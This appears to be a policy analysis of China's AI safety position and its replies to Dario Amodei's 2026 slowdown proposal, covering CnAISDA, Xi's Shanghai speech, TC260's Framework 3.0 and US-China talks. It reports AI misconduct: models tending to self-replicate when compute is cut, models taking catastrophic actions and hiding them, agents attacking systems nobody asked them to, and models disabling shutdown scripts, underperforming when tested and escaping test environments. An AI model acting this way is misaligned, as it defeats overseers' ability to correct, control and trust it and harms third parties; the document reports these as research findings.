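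A *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng, and *China Daily* published the interview. Both papers answer to the Party, so a respected scientist could evidently argue in public for slowing down, at least when he tied the argument to official policy. This is decent evidence that the Party tolerated such arguments, but it doesn't show that the Party endorsed them. *China Daily* added that the views did not necessarily represent its own, and the interview commits no ministry to anything. The paper's readers are also largely foreign, and an interview about caution may help China look responsible abroad. Yao's article appeared in *Beijing Review*, another state publication, so state media published both positions.

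### Safety research within the formula

Chinese researchers have also built institutions around the idea that safety and development belong together. At a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, a group of them announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries, most of which don't have "development" in their names.

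Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works. Some of them study loss of control. Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory put 21 language models in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as a cut in their computing resources. Concordia AI reports that more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. A team from Tsinghua and another founding member, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, ran 14,400 simulations of high-stakes decisions with 12 models. Many of the models took catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them, and stronger reasoning often made this worse.

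A supporter of a pause could use these results as evidence that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them. Other members of the association focused on standards and company practice. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote in January 2026 that industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety kernel" (安全内核) inside its "development flywheel" (发展飞轮). The academy works closely with an industry alliance that, in December 2024, persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to promise dedicated safety teams and rigorous testing. The promises are voluntary, and they put less weight on defining critical risk thresholds than a set of international commitments made in Seoul earlier that year.

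This way of working gives researchers a role in policy without requiring them to oppose AI development, but it limits what they can do when a model does badly in a test. When CnAISDA launched, Concordia AI could not tell what domestic authority CnAISDA had, how it related to the government or how well it could test models. CnAISDA's members can show that a model copies itself or hides its actions, but only the developer or a regulator can decide to stop the model.

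## July to December 2026: Beijing's answer to the American slowdown call

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, published in English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He said AI must always be under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He wanted countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI was advancing so fast. He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

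For China itself, Xi wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Ambassador Zhang Jun had used a similar image at the UN in 2023, when he warned against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse", in a passage that MIRI quotes. Both men wanted AI kept under control, but Xi also wanted it to develop quickly. He did not mention a pause or a slowdown, and he spoke eight weeks before American executives called for one, so his speech was a statement of China's own approach, not a response to their call.

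DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* includes conflicting views from specialists on whether Xi was worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, noted that Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she thought it unclear whether China's leaders shared the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broad idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement and power.

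Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi prominently mentioned "inherent and secondary risks". Lu thinks this is because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, which makes the dangers less distant and gives Beijing a reason to show foreign audiences that it takes them seriously. The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is weak evidence of concern about misalignment, because China's frameworks count even a cut-off of foreign chips as an inherent risk.

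Other officials also stressed security before the American call. On 21 August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, said that "when security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development". His speech, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), repeats Chen Wenqing's image of the two wings of a bird. Sun's sentence is almost the reverse of Zhou Hongyi's 2023 saying about the greatest insecurity, but both are consistent with the Party's formula.

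### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. In January he had thought this impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. He changed his mind partly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

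Amodei calls his proposal "pacing". It is a slowdown and not a pause, since he says it does not mean "halting model training or technical progress". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and he proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
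2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

In the essay, Amodei also wrote that the United States and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese use of data centres abroad.

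Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman*. On 14 September, however, President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, the Associated Press reported. Beijing was therefore responding to a proposal from businessmen that their own president had rejected, and had no offer from the American government to accept or refuse.

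### The Chinese replies

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay came out, a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. As far as is known, Chen wrote it independently of the American call. China Daily's summary of the essay, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), does not mention a slowdown. In Cowhig's English translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

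Most of the dangers Chen describes come from people who use AI against China: hostile forces who spread political rumours, hackers who find weaknesses in computer systems, and foreign spies who collect data. But Chen also warns that AI is developing faster than laws, ethical standards and institutions, which is close to Amodei's starting point. Amodei would slow the technology so that safeguards can catch up, whereas Chen would speed up the safeguards through new laws, stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor risks. China would meanwhile continue to develop its own chips and software.

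Beijing first replied directly on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's essay. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry was harsher and said the essay showed that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan found the ministry's remarks in the Global Times.

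The same day, TC260, the standards committee behind China's earlier AI safety frameworks, released version 3.0 of the framework. Amodei's essay had come out only two days earlier, so the committee could not have drafted the framework as a reply. Guo still cited it the next day as part of a reply to the essay.

On 15 September a reporter asked Guo about the American calls for a slowdown and how China assessed the risks of AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports his answer. He said China "puts equal emphasis on development and security" (Xinhua's paraphrase) and takes inherent and secondary risks seriously. He said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN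 should be the main channel for governing AI.

Here an official clearly used the formula to answer a slowdown proposal, so the contrast between the two no longer rests on inference alone. Guo rejected the tone of the American proposal and offered a different programme, but he did not say that slowing AI would be wrong, that China would refuse to do it, or what China would do if every country agreed to slow down. Rao's headline, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), goes further than Guo's words.

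### What Framework 3.0 changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the structure of the earlier versions and updates the list of risks. In the preface, TC260 explains that AI is moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". The framework now lists agents first among the risks from the use of AI. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its instructions, use a tool an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. An appendix covers how to manage these risks. The framework also warns that agents may launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

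The language on loss of control is stronger too. Version 2.0 did not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence. Version 3.0 says AI has already begun to speed up its own progress by improving itself, and that whether this will exceed human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance", in the English text that MIRI quotes. TC260 also cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei.

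These passages help answer the question that divided the specialists in July, although they do not reveal what Xi meant. The people who draft China's technical guidance evidently have misaligned AI in mind. They even call for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks" and for timely action against threats to human survival.

Yet TC260 keeps the old order of priorities. It repeats the principle of equal emphasis and calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It recommends regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where developers can try new products and correct mistakes. None of its chapters is about slowing or halting development. It also lists export controls among the inherent risks, so by its standard Amodei's chip policy is a threat to AI *anquan*.

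### Was the slowdown a way to contain China?

The September replies to Amodei's proposal relied almost entirely on the objection that it was a means of holding China back. A separate objection, that slowing AI is wrong in itself because a country that stops developing becomes less secure, played little part in them.

The Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, collected several versions of it. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Telecoms expert Ma Jihua told Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, that American companies had become nervous about China's progress. "No company will actually slow down", Ma said, because each wants the others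 to slow while it keeps going.

Amodei's own text supports much of this. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Democracies would agree on the rules among themselves and approach China later, if they could. The chip controls would hold China back whether or not American companies slowed down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

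But the charge that safety was only a pretext is much weaker. The dangers Amodei describes arose in American laboratories, and TC260 described very similar ones two days later. The limits on the pace of progress would also bind American companies first, and Amodei's November essay proposes writing them into law, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Ma has a better case about what companies had done by mid-September. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow AI development.

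The two halves of Amodei's plan, an American slowdown and chip controls on China, probably depend on each other. According to Qi, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. A country with a long lead can lose some time and stay ahead, so chip controls that protect the lead also make a slowdown less risky for the United States. The same controls hurt China and give it nothing in return. China therefore has good reason to refuse the plan, even if Amodei is sincere about safety.

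In a letter to the editor of The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks he asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

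### A slowdown for both sides

The containment objection would not apply to an agreement under which both countries slowed down equally, inspected each other's laboratories and dropped the chip controls, because China would bear no burden that the United States did not share. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, complained to Qi of American zero-sum thinking but also said AI's challenges require coordination, "especially among major economies". Zhou did not propose an equal slowdown, but it would be one form of such coordination.

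An equal slowdown could preserve the American lead. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and both sides halve their pace. The Chinese developers would then need a year to reach today's American level. In that year the Americans would make six months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability would stay the same. Under a shared ceiling on capability, Chinese developers could close the gap by advancing until they reached the ceiling.

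| Arrangement | American developers | Chinese developers | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan, with no Chinese agreement | Slow down | Get fewer chips | Protected by the controls |
| Equal slowdown without export controls | Slow down | Slow down equally | Stays about the same |
| Shared ceiling without export controls | Stop at the ceiling | Catch up, then stop | Shrinks |

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to push China towards a mutual agreement. The threat might bring China into talks, but it would also revive the containment objection while those talks went on.

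The harm to China from staying in second place depends on how far behind it is. Qi cites a Stanford report that found a difference of only 2.7% in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models. If that figure is a good guide, an equal slowdown would preserve only a small disadvantage, and China has less reason to fear one. An American advantage in chips or AI research could still be much larger than the difference in test scores.

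### Do China's statements leave room for a deal?

MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, thinks China is open to an agreement. Its memo, updated on 13 October, collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including Ding Xuexiang's warning about reckless competition, Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", and Xi's speech in July. MIRI argues that a government that warns about loss of control, asks for international rules and supports UN talks has already accepted much of the reasoning behind a deal.

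The best precedent in the memo is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Both powers accepted this restriction on a particular use of AI despite their rivalry, but neither had to give up a commercial product or slow any research.

There are good reasons to doubt that this willingness extends to a halt. In the official statements in the memo, Beijing calls for control, testing and shared rules, but not for a halt or a slowdown. The strongest warnings about extinction come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who do not speak for the government. MIRI's selection also makes the official texts look more favourable than they are. MIRI quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he attacks the overstretching of national security. It also quotes Framework 3.0 on self-improving AI but leaves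 out the principle that makes innovation the first priority.

The memo is more convincing as evidence that China would talk. An official who believed lack of development was the only real danger would have no reason to keep calling for international rules on loss of control. None of the quoted officials says whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories, or a limit that applied before a model had caused any harm.

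### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two presidents discussed AI twice that autumn. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after the September summit, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called an "incident reporting hotline".

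The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase China had used since 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

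A hotline can help two governments respond to an accident and avoid mistaking it for an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds. The reported results include no slowdown, capability threshold or laboratory inspections, and they fit easily with China's existing position. They did, however, give the two governments a place to discuss such limits, which the 2023 pause letter never did.

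### Moonshot removes some hacking skills

While the governments talked, the Beijing-based company Moonshot accepted a less capable model to limit misuse. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October.

Moonshot reduced one dangerous skill in its model without delaying all AI development, which is the kind of trade the Party's formula allows. But the company published the model's weights on 4 November and could not recall them afterward, and anyone who has them could try to restore the skill through further training. Moonshot's decision was a company's choice and is not proof of state policy.
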